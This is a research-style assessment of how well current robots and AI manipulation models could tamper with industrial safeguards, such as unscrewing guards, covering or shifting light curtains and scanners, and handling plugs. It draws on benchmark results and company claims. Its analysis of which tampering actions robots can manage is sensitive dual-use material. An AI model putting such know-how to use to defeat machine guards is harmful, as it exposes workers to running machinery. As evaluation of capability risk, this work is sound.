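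A smoke detector isn't a machine safeguard as defined here, and this was ordinary maintenance, but prying out a battery takes the same movements whether or not it is then replaced. The demonstration shows that an arm with a simple gripper can do it when a person has recorded the movements, which is evidence at the second level (a script with known positions). The battery was in view at the start, so the robot didn't have to take the detector off a ceiling or open its cover. The method also requires recorded movements for that detector model.

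### The distance to a real machine guard

Ishikura and colleagues' robots come closest to removing a guard, since they unscrew metal panels and lift them off. However, the outdoor units are at most 90 cm wide and 75 cm high, and their panels are thin sheet metal. A machine guard can be twice as long and weigh 20 kilograms. It is also fixed in place, so the robot has to reach all the way around it, often from a floor less steady than a factory mounting.

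Safety rules change the last two steps. The EU's Machinery Directive requires the fasteners of a fixed guard to stay attached to the guard or the machine when someone removes the guard, so a robot doesn't have to catch loose screws. It also requires that, where possible, the guard can't stay in place without its fasteners. This makes the final screw more awkward to remove, because the panel may start to fall as soon as that screw comes loose.

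Current robots look close to being able to remove a light guard with a dozen ordinary screws, if someone prepares the robot. At 98.8% per screw, a robot would remove all twelve about 87% of the time, and a person controlling it remotely could deal with a screw that stuck. For a heavy guard, a single arm would need a support, a lifting aid or a second arm to share the load. None of the recycling robots has done this with a panel of that size.

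Special fasteners would widen the gap, because a planner could buy the matching bit for an unusual head, while a robot on its own would have to find one. The recycling studies report no results for rivets or one-way screws. Ishikura and colleagues propose drilling or milling the units their system couldn't open, but they haven't tested this.

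## Covering or displacing sensors

Many sensors need a clear view of the area they monitor, so they sit in the open, where a robot can reach them without unscrewing anything. Blocking one takes little more than pick-and-place (picking up an object and putting it down somewhere else), so covering a sensor is the least demanding action in the four families of tampering. It usually doesn't defeat a safeguard, though, because a safety sensor stops the machine when its view is blocked.

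### Putting an object in place

Robots are good at pick-and-place when they have been trained on the specific task. In RoboChallenge, the π0.5 model put a cup on a coaster in 9 of 10 attempts and stacked bowls and coloured blocks in 10 of 10, after separate fine-tuning for each task. Yakefu and colleagues consider simple tasks like these largely solved for strong models.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, fine-tuned five VLAs on the same 100 demonstrations of putting a mug on a coaster and gave each 25 attempts. π0.5 succeeded every time, which suggests that its true success rate is at least about 89%. The other four did much worse, succeeding in 56%, 48%, 12% and 0% of attempts.

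The shape of the object also matters. In *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a robot tried to place each of ten everyday objects 20 times. Using the paper's method, it succeeded 18 times with a remote control and 18 with a block, but only 9 with an orange. Someone who wanted a robot to cover a sensor could choose an object that is easy to grip. A test task in *R2S-Eval* (2026) is closer to covering a sensor. The robot puts an upside-down cup over a ball, and the attempt counts only if the cup covers the ball completely.

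Robots are far less reliable without training on the task. Nguyen and colleagues also ran tests in homes, offices, factories and other everyday places, where evaluators made up tasks using whatever objects were available. None of the eight AI systems succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any category, including pick-and-place. On the tasks evaluators rated easiest, the overall success rate was 31%. If covering a sensor is about that easy and the attempts are independent, a robot with four tries would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once.

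A coaster on a table is also an easier target than many sensors. A scanner may be at ankle height and a camera near the ceiling, and an object has nothing to rest on in front of a sensor on a bare wall. A person controlling the robot remotely could handle most of these difficulties, because an error of a centimetre or two often doesn't matter when only blocking the view.

### How safety sensors respond to a blocked view

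A light curtain or safety laser scanner sends the machine an "on" signal while its field is clear, and the machine may run only while it receives that signal. When something interrupts the field, the device switches the signal off, and a light-curtain manual from the manufacturer Omron defines this off state as one that does not permit the machine to operate. The sensor responds the same way to a cardboard box as to a person's arm, so a robot that puts a box in the field stops the machine.

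A dirty window weakens the light without fully blocking it. According to SICK's *outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022), the manual for an outdoor safety scanner, the device continuously measures how dirty its cover is. As dirt builds up, the scanner displays a warning and then switches off all its safety outputs. Blocking the sensors that measure the dirt has the same effect, even if the cover is clean. Glare from the sun or a lamp can also cause a warning and then a stop. Banner's *S4B Safety Light Curtain* describes a weak-beam indicator that warns staff, while the curtain is still working, that the window may need cleaning.

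These devices err on the side of stopping the machine, and they sometimes stop it unnecessarily. Keyence's *Troubleshooting the OSSD Operation* lists several reasons a scanner may switch off when its field is empty, including interference from another scanner and a slight tilt that brings the floor into view.

Standards also sort optical safety devices into types and specify how each type must respond to its own faults. Type 4 is the strictest. ABB's *Optical Safety devices* explains that a fault in a Type 4 device must not affect the safety function. The outputs must switch off immediately, or stay off the next time something interrupts the field. For Type 3, Leuze's *Electro-sensitive protective devices* gives five seconds as one permitted limit for detecting a fault that reduces the sensor's ability to detect people. The device must then switch off both outputs and lock. Type 2 devices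 rely on periodic tests, and ABB notes that a fault can cause a malfunction between tests.

The machine's safety controller can run its own checks. ABB describes a software function for simpler safety sensors that detects when a sensor has lost its ability to detect, responds too slowly or has a signal stuck at "on". A stuck signal is especially relevant to tampering because a defeated sensor has to keep signalling that the field is clear.

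All these sources describe how the devices are designed to behave, which is weaker evidence than a test in which people try to defeat them. The German inspectors' cases include a few light curtains and similar devices that people did defeat, though the counts don't include the methods used. Still, according to all the manuals, a blocked view leads to a stop, which is the basic purpose of the device.

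A robot can stop a machine by covering its safety sensor, which may be expensive for the factory but doesn't expose anyone to a running machine. The greater danger may be that if a robot kept blocking a light curtain by accident, the repeated stops would give workers a reason to bypass the curtain themselves.

### Ordinary cameras and sensors

An ordinary camera or light sensor may use optics similar to those in a safety-rated sensor, but because it isn't safety-rated, no safety standard requires it to check itself or stop the machine when its view is blocked. A security camera with a covered lens sends a dark picture, which triggers an alarm in some systems but not in others. A covered sensor that counts boxes on a conveyor may stop counting or register one continuous box, and whether the machine keeps running depends on its programming.

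Covering one of these sensors would not usually count as defeating a safeguard, because most of them are not there to protect people. The exception is a workplace that uses an ordinary sensor to keep people away from a hazard. If the machine keeps running when that sensor loses its view, which would be a serious design mistake, a robot capable of only basic pick-and-place might be able to remove the protection. Covering a camera could also help with other tampering if staff rely on it to see who is at the machine.

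### Tape, labels and thin sheets

Thin and sticky materials are much harder for a robot to handle than a cup. Hanai, Kiyokawa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robotic Paper Wrapping by Learning Force Control* that small errors in the arm's path or force can tear or wrinkle paper. The same errors can tear or wrinkle tape, which can also stick to itself or to the gripper.

The largest set of real tape trials comes from *TAPESIM* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tape simulator and checks its predictions on a real robot with multi-fingered hands. The researchers fine-tuned a separate VLA for each of three tasks, using between 241 and 284 demonstrations. The table also includes the best result from any tested model on two RoboChallenge tasks.

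| Task | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Peel a strip of tape off a table | 68 of 98 | Luo and colleagues |
| Lift a roll by its loose end and stick that end to a stand | 50 of 71 | Luo and colleagues |
| Wrap tape around the stand at least twice | 4 of 55 | Luo and colleagues |
| Tear off a piece of tape and stick it to a box | 1 of 10 | Yakefu and colleagues |
| Feed scrap paper into a shredder | 3 of 10 | Yakefu and colleagues |

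Peeling the tape took only about 2.5 newtons, so strength was not the obstacle. Luo and colleagues varied the tape's starting position and the length of its loose end but used the same tape product in training and testing. The first two results are therefore fairly good evidence, but only at the third level. A robot that had to peel a strip and then stick it somewhere else would complete both steps about 49% of the time if each step worked as often as in these trials.

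The RoboChallenge tape task is closer to a complete job, and the robot succeeded in only one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 2% and 40%. Across all the models, the average success rate was 8% for tasks with soft or flexible objects, compared with 42% for simple pick-and-place.

Conventional planning works better once the tape is ready to apply. In *Towards Autonomous Tape Handling for Robotic Wound Redressing* (Liang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a robot used two arms to hold a strip of medical tape taut and lower it onto models of body parts. It scanned the surface with cameras and planned a path to press the tape down from the middle outwards without wrinkles. Over ten trials on each of four surfaces, an average of 90% to 100% of the tape's length stuck, compared with 67% to 86% for a simpler method that pushed the tape straight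 down. These figures measure contact between tape and surface, so they can't be compared directly with success rates.

Getting the tape ready was harder. The researchers trained a policy on 100 demonstrations to scrape up the edge of the tape with a 3D-printed fingernail, because most robot hands don't have nails. The policy lifted about 12 mm of tape from human skin or a tape roll, and 19 mm from artificial skin. The fingertip started roughly in line with the tape. A person still had to grasp the loosened tape, by hand or by controlling the robot. The strips for the placement tests were already cut to length.

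Some results with other thin materials are better. *PEARS* (2026) reports 284 successes in 300 test attempts at transferring a thin sheet, after 100 practice attempts in each of three training runs. *Physical Words* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its touch-sensing policy picked up A4 paper more successfully than rival methods, including against unfamiliar backgrounds. In *ManiWAV* (2024), a robot chose between two kinds of hook-and-loop tape by sliding along them and listening to the sound, then laid a piece over some wires. It chose correctly in 90% of attempts and completed the placement in 80%. The rates in that test are all multiples of ten, which suggests few attempts.

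None of these studies tests labels or stickers. Factories have long used machines that apply labels from a roll to products on a conveyor, but they work with known products in known positions. A sticker would probably be easier for a robot to apply than tape if a person had already peeled off the backing and put the sticker in its gripper, since the robot wouldn't have to find a loose edge or cut anything.

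### Moving a fixed sensor

A robot could also try to move the sensor. It would first have to loosen the mounting, which is ordinary screwdriver work. Shifting the sensor without stopping the machine is harder, because turning a scanner by one degree moves its field by almost 9 cm at five metres. This could bring the floor or a wall into view, and Keyence lists both as reasons for a scanner to switch off.

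Light curtains are also sensitive to alignment. ABB says the light of a Type 4 device may spread by at most 2.5 degrees, which is about 13 cm over a gap of three metres. If a robot turns the sending unit by much more than 2.5 degrees, the light no longer reaches the receiver and the machine stops.

Robot arms are good at moving something by a set distance. Yakefu and colleagues, for example, chose arms that can repeat a movement to within about a millimetre. But the robot would also need to know how far to move the sensor and hold it there while tightening the screws, which tends to twist the part. A robot can feel when a plug has found its socket, but it can't feel whether a sensor on an adjustable bracket is in the right position, so it might discover a mistake only when the machine stops. None of the studies described so far has a robot loosen a mounted part, shift it by a chosen amount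 and fasten it again, so they give no success rate for the complete action.

Routine inspections could also reveal a sensor that had been moved but still reported a clear field. A scanner manual hosted by ManualsHive requires staff to check the fixing screws and alignment, look for signs of manipulation, and deliberately interrupt the protective field while the machine is running to confirm that the dangerous movement stops immediately. A scanner that no longer covered the right area would probably fail the interruption test.

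## Humanoid robots compared with fixed robot arms

Arms bolted to a bench, a gantry or a factory floor did nearly all the precise work described so far, usually with cameras in fixed positions. These arms are a good model for a robot that tampers with the machine it already serves. To tamper with equipment elsewhere on a site, a robot would have to walk or roll to the device, bring its hands to the right height and stay steady while it pushed. Humanoids have bodies suited to this, but most published figures on their precise work come from the companies that make or use them.

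### What a fixed base provides

An engineer can calibrate a bolted-down arm once, matching the camera's measurements to the arm's movements, and the result stays valid until something shifts. Calibrating Ishikura and colleagues' unscrewing cell took about 4.5 hours. A mobile robot can calibrate its cameras to its own arms in the same way, but it has to measure its position again each time it stops at a cabinet. Galbot's heavy-duty humanoid, the S1, uses cameras to position itself to within centimetres, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (*首款搭载宁德时代电池的人形机器人上岗*, 2026). One centimetre is at least 25 times the clearance of the Harting connectors that Stranghöner and colleagues used.

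Manufacturers' precision figures don't include errors in locating the robot's base. Tsinghua University's *7轴自适应机械臂*, the specification of a force-controlled arm, lists a repeatability of ±0.05 mm, which is how closely the arm returns to the same point relative to its base. If the base is 10 mm from where the software places it, the gripper is also off by 10 mm, and the robot has to correct the error by sight and touch. Ma and colleagues' policy could correct errors by feel, but it became less reliable once the error reached 2–3 mm. A mobile robot would therefore need a good camera view before it started to feel for the socket.

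A humanoid standing on its legs can sway while it works. If its shoulders are 1.3 m above its ankles, a sway of a tenth of a degree moves the shoulders by about 2.3 mm. The robot's joint sensors can measure much of this movement, and its arms can compensate if the controller is fast enough.

Pushing is also harder for a legged robot than for a fixed arm, because the reaction force pushes the robot backwards. LimX Dynamics lists the weight of its 165 cm legged humanoid as no more than 55 kg. Suppose a 55 kg robot has its centre of mass 10 cm in front of its heels and pushes horizontally at a height of 1.2 m. It begins to tip at 55 × 9.8 × 0.1 / 1.2, or about 45 newtons, while inserting a stiff plug can take 50 newtons. The robot could lean into the push or put one foot back, though it might lurch forward when the plug suddenly went in. It could also brace with one hand, but it may need that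 hand to hold the cable.

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car company, has tested its legged humanoid CyberOne on an assembly line. Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* describes a controller that works out each movement in less than a millisecond. The controller prioritizes balance, then safety, then the task, so the hand loses accuracy first when these conflict. Xiaomi trained it on thousands of simulated robots with hundreds of millions of random disturbances, then used it on the factory robots without further adjustment.

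Many factory humanoids have wheels, which avoid most of the balance problem. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) reports that the robot maker AgiBot sold nearly 100 two-armed, wheeled A2-W robots to a car-parts company in Mianyang. A wheeled robot can roll up to a cabinet on a flat factory floor, but stairs, ladders and cable trenches would stop it.

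A robot that moves around a site doesn't need a human shape, either. A mobile manipulator is an arm on a wheeled platform. One Chinese manufacturer claims in a draft stock-market filing, HKEX's *歷史、發展及公司架構*, that power companies have used its mobile manipulators in batches for live electrical work since 2020, though the claim doesn't include a success rate. Someone who wanted to send a robot to a distant cabinet might still do better with a good arm on a cart than with a humanoid.

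### Strength, hands and touch

Humanoids differ greatly in strength. AgiBot specifies a load of at least 0.5 kg for each arm of its small X1, which stands 130 cm tall. That load weighs about 5 newtons, a tenth of the force that a stiff plug can require. Other humanoids are far stronger than a typical precision arm. Galbot's S1 can carry 50 kg with both arms, while the force-controlled arm in the Tsinghua specification has a payload of 4 kg. Based on its 50 kg capacity, the S1 could lift a 20 kg machine guard, although gripping a wide panel by its edge is harder than carrying a compact load of the same weight.

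A robot as strong as the S1 doesn't necessarily have the precision that makers advertise for the best hands. A Global Times (2026) report from a robot conference in Beijing describes a hand shown by Yue Quan Bionics with 38 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), a grip of 330 newtons and fingertip repeatability of 0.04 mm. The grip is many times stronger than that of the tool-using hand in *Mana*, and probably strong enough to cut a thin copper wire with pliers. But the 0.04 mm describes only the movement of the fingers. On a humanoid, the arm and swaying body would add error, and no robot can place a fingertip that accurately on a cabinet whose position it knows only to a centimetre.

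Good robot hands are now cheap enough that price is not much of a barrier. Industry insiders told Global Times that high-end models cost about 10,000 yuan ($1,490), down from tens of thousands a few years ago. Many humanoids still use simpler ones. LimX offers a two-fingered gripper that only opens and closes, a three-fingered gripper with four driven joints and a five-fingered hand with six. The two-fingered gripper may be enough for most plugs, since robots with two-fingered grippers achieved nearly all the laboratory results.

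At a trade fair in Shanghai, a technical representative of the hand maker Linkerbot told the South Korean business newspaper 머니투데이 that handling screws, chips and other parts under 5 mm requires precise control based on pressure sensing in the fingertips. He said the company's hands could already thread a needle and pick up thin paper, but could not yet unscrew the caps of bottles that vary in size, thickness and surface. Handling unfamiliar screws, knobs and locking collars is more like opening those bottles than threading a needle, because it depends more on the hand adapting to different objects than on precision.

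Touch helps most when the hand blocks the camera's view. Another exhibitor in Beijing, BrainCo, covers the whole palm of its hand with touch sensors to detect whether an object is soft, hard or slipping. CyberOne combines cameras on the front of its body and at the wrist with sensors in its fingertips. It sometimes failed to detect contact with cameras alone, because of reflections or a partly hidden part, and with touch alone it could mistake two fingers brushing against each other for contact with the part. Using both solved both problems, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found for terminal heads on a fixed arm.

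### CATL's Xiaomo

The most relevant humanoid result comes from CATL, the world's largest maker of electric-car batteries. Since December 2025, a robot called Xiaomo, or Moz, has connected finished battery packs to test equipment at the company's plant in Luoyang. Workers used to do this by hand, risking an electric arc from plugs carrying several hundred volts. According to Assembly Magazine's *Battery Manufacturer to Deploy Humanoid Robots on the Assembly Line* (2026), the robot runs on a vision-language-action (VLA) model and adjusts its posture and force as it plugs in and unplugs flexible cables. More than 99% of its connections succeed, and it works about as fast as a skilled worker.

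Both claims come from CATL. Gasgoo's *CATL brings humanoid robots onto battery lines in scale manufacturing* (2025) cites a press release on the company's WeChat account, and Tang also attributes the details to CATL in *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant*. None of these reports gives the number of attempts or explains whether a retry counts as a success or how often people step in. The missing number of attempts is probably a smaller problem than the uncertainty about how CATL counts successes. Showing a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence takes 299 successes without a failure, and a busy production line could soon supply enough attempts for a good estimate. But if the 99% applies to each plug and a pack needs four, for example, about 4% of packs would have at least one failed connection.

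CATL also says the robot does about three times the daily work of a person. If it works at roughly human speed, the extra output must come from a different way of counting or from longer hours, and working three eight-hour shifts a day would account for all of it.

Xiaomo almost certainly moves on wheels. Dir.bg's *CATL внедрява човекоподобни роботи при сглобяването на батерии*, a Bulgarian news report, describes two arms on a wheeled platform that adjusts to the height of the work. Robotic Gizmos, a gadget site, shared the June 2025 launch announcement, which also called the Moz1 a wheeled humanoid. Humanoid.Guide's *Moz1* calls it bipedal, but this catalogue entry is marked "Not Verified" and is the weakest of the three sources. Xiaomo's results are therefore no evidence that a legged robot could hold steady enough for the same work.

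Xiaomo's station varies more than most laboratory set-ups. Gasgoo reports that the tests involve many product variants in small batches, and that the robot handles parts that arrive out of position and connection points that change. But Xiaomo works at only one stage of one production line, on CATL's own battery packs, so the result is third-level evidence (a learned policy on a familiar station).

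No outside body appears to have checked the success rate, and other reports raise doubts about how routine the work is. Caixin Global's *CATL Tests Humanoid Robots on Battery Production Lines* (2025) describes the project as a test and a cautious push into robotics, while Assembly Magazine describes deployment at scale. According to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's article, CATL's photographs show a robot without complex, human-like hands, and CATL has not outlined broader plans for humanoids in its factories. Spirit AI, which developed the robot, is also hardly independent of its customer, since CATL's founder backs the company, according to Tang.

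A rival's publicity contradicts CATL's account more directly. 投中网's *宁王严选，银河通用* (2026), a Chinese investment-news article that reads like an advertisement for Galbot, claims that Galbot is the only company of its kind to have passed CATL's acceptance process and the only one with robots working routinely on CATL's production lines. According to the article, Galbot's robots passed in March 2026 and nearly 100 are now at work. If this is true, Xiaomo may still have been a pilot project three months after its launch.

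CATL's own comments are consistent with that reading. In Gasgoo's March 2026 report *The Loop is Closed! Robots Building Batteries for Robots*, a CATL representative calls production-line work a critical step in verifying the robots' stability. Both accounts can be true if CATL had put Xiaomo to work on the line without formally accepting it, but Galbot's supporters also have a commercial reason to leave out a competitor. Galbot's robots carry and pick materials, so its claim, even if correct, doesn't show that they can do Xiaomo's job.

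If CATL's figures are right, they help fill the gap in laboratory evidence on unplugging, because a robot that tests pack after pack has to remove the plugs as well as insert them. However, CATL gives no separate success rate for removal. Test plugs may also be much easier to release than an industrial connector with a locking collar, because they have to come out after every test.

### Other factory work by humanoids and arms

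Two articles by City News Service, a Shanghai news outlet, cover several comparable jobs. *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports on a September 2026 industrial fair where AgiBot's wheeled Genie G2 inserted optical modules, the small plug-in units that connect network equipment to fibre-optic cables. Flexiv, which makes force-controlled arms, demonstrated an arm-based system that plugs memory cards and cooling fans into servers. *New Labor Clocks In* covers the Kuavo humanoids that Leju has placed in a wheel-bearing factory.

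| Robot | Body | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomo | Two arms on wheels | Connect high-voltage test plugs | Above 99%, near a skilled worker's speed |
| Genie G2 | Two arms on wheels | Insert optical modules | Trade-fair demonstration, no success rate |
| Flexiv system | Robot arm | Install memory cards | In use at a Shanghai factory, no success rate |
| Kuavo | Humanoid, legs or wheels not stated | Load and move parts | Above 98%, 35–40 seconds per loading cycle |
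| CyberOne | Humanoid on legs | Fit nuts to car parts | 98%, up from 90.2% four months earlier |

The Genie G2 and Flexiv's system do similar work, but only Flexiv's is reported to have been installed in a factory to do it. Flexiv's arm uses cameras and force readings to correct its movement during insertion, much as the laboratory systems do. The article describes the Genie G2's task as accurate to the millimetre, which is coarser than the clearances in many connector studies. The article doesn't give the number of attempts or specify who or what was controlling the robot, so the demonstration is evidence only about the hardware.

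Kuavo's figures show how far a humanoid can lag behind people and fixed arms on simple work. A skilled person needs about 15 seconds for the same loading cycle, and a fixed arm can take as little as 10. The work wasn't delicate, since the parts have inner diameters of 80–120 mm, but the robots first had trouble holding them steadily and went through about 15,000 rounds of grasp training. They then needed more training data from the factory to handle oil stains, people walking past and changes in lighting.

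The article's figures suggest light use, although it calls this routine deployment. About a dozen robots handled more than 60,000 parts in around 1,000 hours over a year. If the 1,000 hours are a total for all the robots, each worked for about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks. This reading gives an average of about one part a minute, which fits a loading cycle of 35–40 seconds. If each robot had worked 1,000 hours, a part would have taken more than ten minutes on average.

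CyberOne provides better evidence on small parts. In its first test, the robot worked for three hours at the line's fastest pace, 76 seconds per part, and succeeded 90.2% of the time. It could have handled at most about 142 parts at that pace, so if each part counted as one attempt, the lower bound on the success rate would be about 85%. Xiaomi later reported 98%, one percentage point below a human worker at the same task.

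The nuts are difficult to handle because their grooves change how each one sits in the grip and a magnet pulls on the positioning pin. It isn't entirely clear whether the robot also tightened them. Clubic says it did, as does the Russian technology site ITZine in *Гуманоидный робот Xiaomi закручивает 9 из 10 гаек на автомобильном заводе*. But ITZine's detailed description of the task mentions only taking nuts from an automatic feeder and fixing them on positioning fixtures, so a separate machine may have done the tightening. ITZine reports that the first test was fully autonomous, but the feeder and fixtures make finding parts much easier, and a machine that hasn't been prepared for the robot would have neither.

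Very high success rates tend to come from lighter handling work on lines arranged for robots. 钛媒体's *全球首次人形机器人实现工段全覆盖* reports that eight humanoids run a section of a tablet factory, testing sound and screens with a 99.9% success rate and a cycle of about 22 seconds. Clubic mentions an AgiBot robot that worked on a tablet line for 64 hours with a 99.99% success rate, and notes that the line was designed for the exercise. These figures show impressive endurance, but they are little evidence of whether the same robots could push a plug into a cabinet or remove a screw.

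### What the best-known makers have shown

Figure, Tesla and Unitree are among the best-known humanoid makers, but their publicity offers less evidence on wiring than CATL's does. According to Clubic, Figure livestreamed its Figure 02 robot doing logistics work for more than 20 hours. The length of the stream doesn't show whether people intervened, and logistics work rarely requires sub-millimetre precision. 投中网 claims that BMW engineers publicly said Figure's robots fell far short of what a production line needs. The article names no engineer and promotes a competitor, so the claim deserves little weight.

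Notebookcheck, a technology site, contrasts Xiaomo's plug work with a Tesla video in which the Optimus humanoid places battery cells in a crate. Tesla's larger problem may be the robot's hands. The digest attached to Caixin's article refers to US media reports that unresolved trouble with the hands delayed plans to put thousands of Optimus robots in factories. The hands could be too imprecise, but they could also be wearing out too quickly or costing too much. Poor durability would matter less for tampering, which might take only a few minutes, than for factory work, where a hand has to last for months.

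Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, told the Shanghai fair that his team had tested advanced AI models on various robots with very impressive results, and that new models might overcome the main obstacles in the next year or two. He didn't say what tasks the robots did, how often they succeeded or who was controlling them. Wang knows the field well, but he also sells the robots, and without those details his remarks are a forecast.

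### The forecast for wire harnesses

*New Labor Clocks In*, by a writer at the market-analysis service CLS Marketwatch, also forecasts that humanoids will not do highly technical car-factory work such as wire-harness assembly for at least another eight years. This seems to contradict CATL's claim that a humanoid already connects flexible cables successfully more than 99% of the time.

Xiaomo's job is very different from assembling a car's wiring harness. Xiaomo connects test cables at one station and later removes them. Workers assembling a harness have to untangle a large bundle with many branches, route it through tight spaces, clip it down and connect many separate plugs. Cables can snag or hide the next connector, and one loose plug can leave the car with a fault. A robot may well be good at inserting plugs long before it can handle the whole bundle.

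The forecast is also about routine factory use, which depends on cost and speed as well as ability. The author puts welding and painting in the same eight-year category, although fixed robots have done both in car factories for decades. The forecast must therefore be about when humanoids will be worth using for these jobs, rather than what robots in general can do. The author gives no source or calculation for the eight years.

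Tampering with a connector can resemble either job. A planned attempt on a single accessible plug is like Xiaomo's work, especially if a person has trained the robot on the same model. Tampering inside an unfamiliar cabinet full of wires is more like assembling a harness, but harder because nobody has arranged the cabinet for a robot. Cost and speed would matter less than they do to a car manufacturer, so a humanoid could become capable of some tampering well before it was worth using to assemble harnesses.

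## Results on independent tests and unfamiliar equipment

CATL's 99% and most of the other high success rates come from people who built, sold or bought the robot. Even when reported honestly, such figures can overstate how well the robot would work elsewhere. Developers usually test with the parts, cameras and lighting they used in training, and they choose which version of a policy to score. That choice alone can inflate a result. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a policy, each with a true success rate of 80%, and tests each one ten times. There is a 43% chance that at least one version succeeds every time, and the developer may publish only that result.

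Sanctuary AI, a Canadian robotics company, reports a success rate above 99.5% for a robot that plugs a flexible wire into a target moving along a conveyor. The company's press release doesn't give the number of attempts, but at 2.54 seconds per cycle the robot could make about 1,400 in an hour, so the company could easily have collected enough data to support that rate. The company compared the result with a car-parts customer's production benchmarks, which is better than using only its own, but the figure covers one plugging task for one customer.

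Yakefu and colleagues compared testers, including newcomers who had only the written task instructions. The newcomers' results varied more because they unknowingly put objects sometimes where the model worked well and sometimes where it didn't. An unfamiliar plant is more like the newcomers' tests, since nobody there has placed the equipment to suit the robot.

### Table30 and the network cable

Yakefu and colleagues' RoboChallenge project lets outsiders test their models on ten shared robots of four types. Its set of 30 tasks, Table30, includes one directly relevant to tampering, in which a two-armed robot has to insert two network plugs. Entrants fine-tune their models on demonstrations from the organisers, who then set up the scene and score ten attempts per task. The robot can retry a step, but the organisers end the attempt after more than four consecutive failed retries.

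In the original tests, π0.5 inserted both plugs in 2 of 10 attempts. It scored 65 of 100 points for partial progress, so it often got well into the task before failing. The robots had no force sensors, and the models received images of only 224 by 224 pixels, which makes it much harder to line up a plug with a narrow opening.

*DM0* (2026), from the Chinese companies Dexmal and StepFun, reports a much better result. The model, which uses 728-by-728-pixel images, succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. The table compares DM0 with three other models on tasks similar to parts of a tampering job. Each model was fine-tuned separately for each task.

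| Successes in 10 attempts | DM0 | GigaBrain-0.1 | Spirit-v1.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert two network plugs | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Turn on a light switch | 8 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Press three buttons in order | 9 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Open a drawer | 10 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Tear off tape and stick it to a box | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Average over all 30 tasks | 62% | 52% | 51% | 43% |

The DM0 paper describes the network-cable result as perfect or near-perfect, which is generous, since eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. DM0's lead over π0.5 is probably real, because a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time if the two models were equally good. However, with 30 tasks to compare, one or two such gaps could easily appear by chance. An attempt counts as a success only if both plugs go in. If the plugs were equally difficult and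 independent, DM0 would insert each one about 89% of the time, so it might do better than 80% on a job with a single plug.

DM0, the best model in this comparison, was not tested fully independently. Its developer, Dexmal, helped to design and run RoboChallenge and employs most of the people who created it. The scores may still be accurate, and others can repeat the test because the team published its trained models and the code to run them. But DM0's developers probably understood the benchmark unusually well, and they may have put a different amount of effort into training than the organisers did when they fine-tuned π0.5.

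Scores fall sharply when one model has to do many tasks. DM0 averaged 37.3% when a single model handled all the tasks for one type of robot, compared with 17.7% for π0.5 and 9% for π0. On the network cable, DM0 dropped from 8 successes out of 10 to 2, and the other two models never succeeded. The comparison may favour DM0, since its team pooled data from all available tasks for each robot, while the π models were trained on only a small sample. In both cases the model had been trained on demonstrations of the network-cable task, so even the 2 out of 10 doesn't measure performance on an unfamiliar task.

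These scores are from before 10 February 2026, and newer models may well do better. On the tape task, for example, π0.5 succeeded once in the original tests, but GigaBrain-0.1 later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. DM0 still failed every attempt at 5 of the 30 tasks, including scanning a QR code on a box and clearing a dining table.

Table30 tests models on the kind of station where the organisers recorded the demonstrations, and the reference photographs for staging each scene also come from those recordings. The results are therefore third-level evidence (a learned policy on a familiar station), but the staging is stricter than most developers use. None of the tasks involves removing a screw or connecting a bare wire.

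### From simulation to a shared workcell

Another way to make a test independent is to let entrants develop their software elsewhere and then run it on a robot that the organisers control. Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, did this in its AI for Industry Challenge, where robots had to handle and insert cables. Intrinsic's *Unlocking the value of Physical AI for manufacturing* (2026) says the contest drew more than 5,000 participants in 1,600 teams.

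The contest had three stages. In the first, a three-month qualifying round, teams trained models with simulators of their choice, and Intrinsic scored all the models in one simulator, Gazebo. About 2% of teams (31) advanced, according to the organisers' forum post *AIC Qualification Phase Results & Advancing Teams*. In the second stage, those teams built complete cable-handling systems with Intrinsic's development software and vision model. In the third, the best ten ran their systems remotely on a real workcell at Intrinsic's headquarters, some from thousands of miles away. The five winners shared $180,000, and Intrinsic celebrated them in September 2026.

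Remote deployment made it harder for finalists to tune the physical set-up, for instance by moving a lamp or placing the socket favourably. However, they had months to prepare for one announced task and could use Intrinsic's own tools to do so. The final therefore tested the step from simulation to reality, but not whether a robot could handle a cabinet its developers had not been told about. Intrinsic's overview of the contest lists the prize money but not the finalists' success rates. A ranking does not show how reliable the systems were, because the best of ten could succeed almost every time or only occasionally.

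Robotics Handbook's *Intrinsic AI Challenge*, a participant's account, describes a system that scored 286 of 300 points at plugging in a fibre-optic cable when it had the exact positions of the parts. It calls the real-world evaluation "a different animal entirely" and attributes the difficulty to a shortage of training data. Zhu and colleagues' simulated policies also did far worse with camera images than with exact positions. The contest score is based on points rather than completed insertions, so it can't be compared directly with Zhu and colleagues' success rates.

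The contest also hints at how much expertise this work requires. One team wanted to see what an AI coding agent could achieve when supervised by non-experts. The team apparently didn't qualify, since its message wished good luck to those who had. If such agents improve, people without robotics training might be able to prepare a robot for an insertion task.

ManipulationNet, an international testing project, sends participants standard kits of parts so they can run the same physical tasks on their own robots. Its software gives the instructions and collects the results. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes a test in which the robot puts pegs into smaller and smaller holes. An AI system scores the robots, and experts, including two NIST researchers, check the scores. A test like this can show the clearance between peg and hole at which a robot starts to fail, which would be more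 useful for assessing tampering than a success rate at a single clearance. However, participants can practise with the kit, so a high score wouldn't necessarily carry over to unfamiliar parts.

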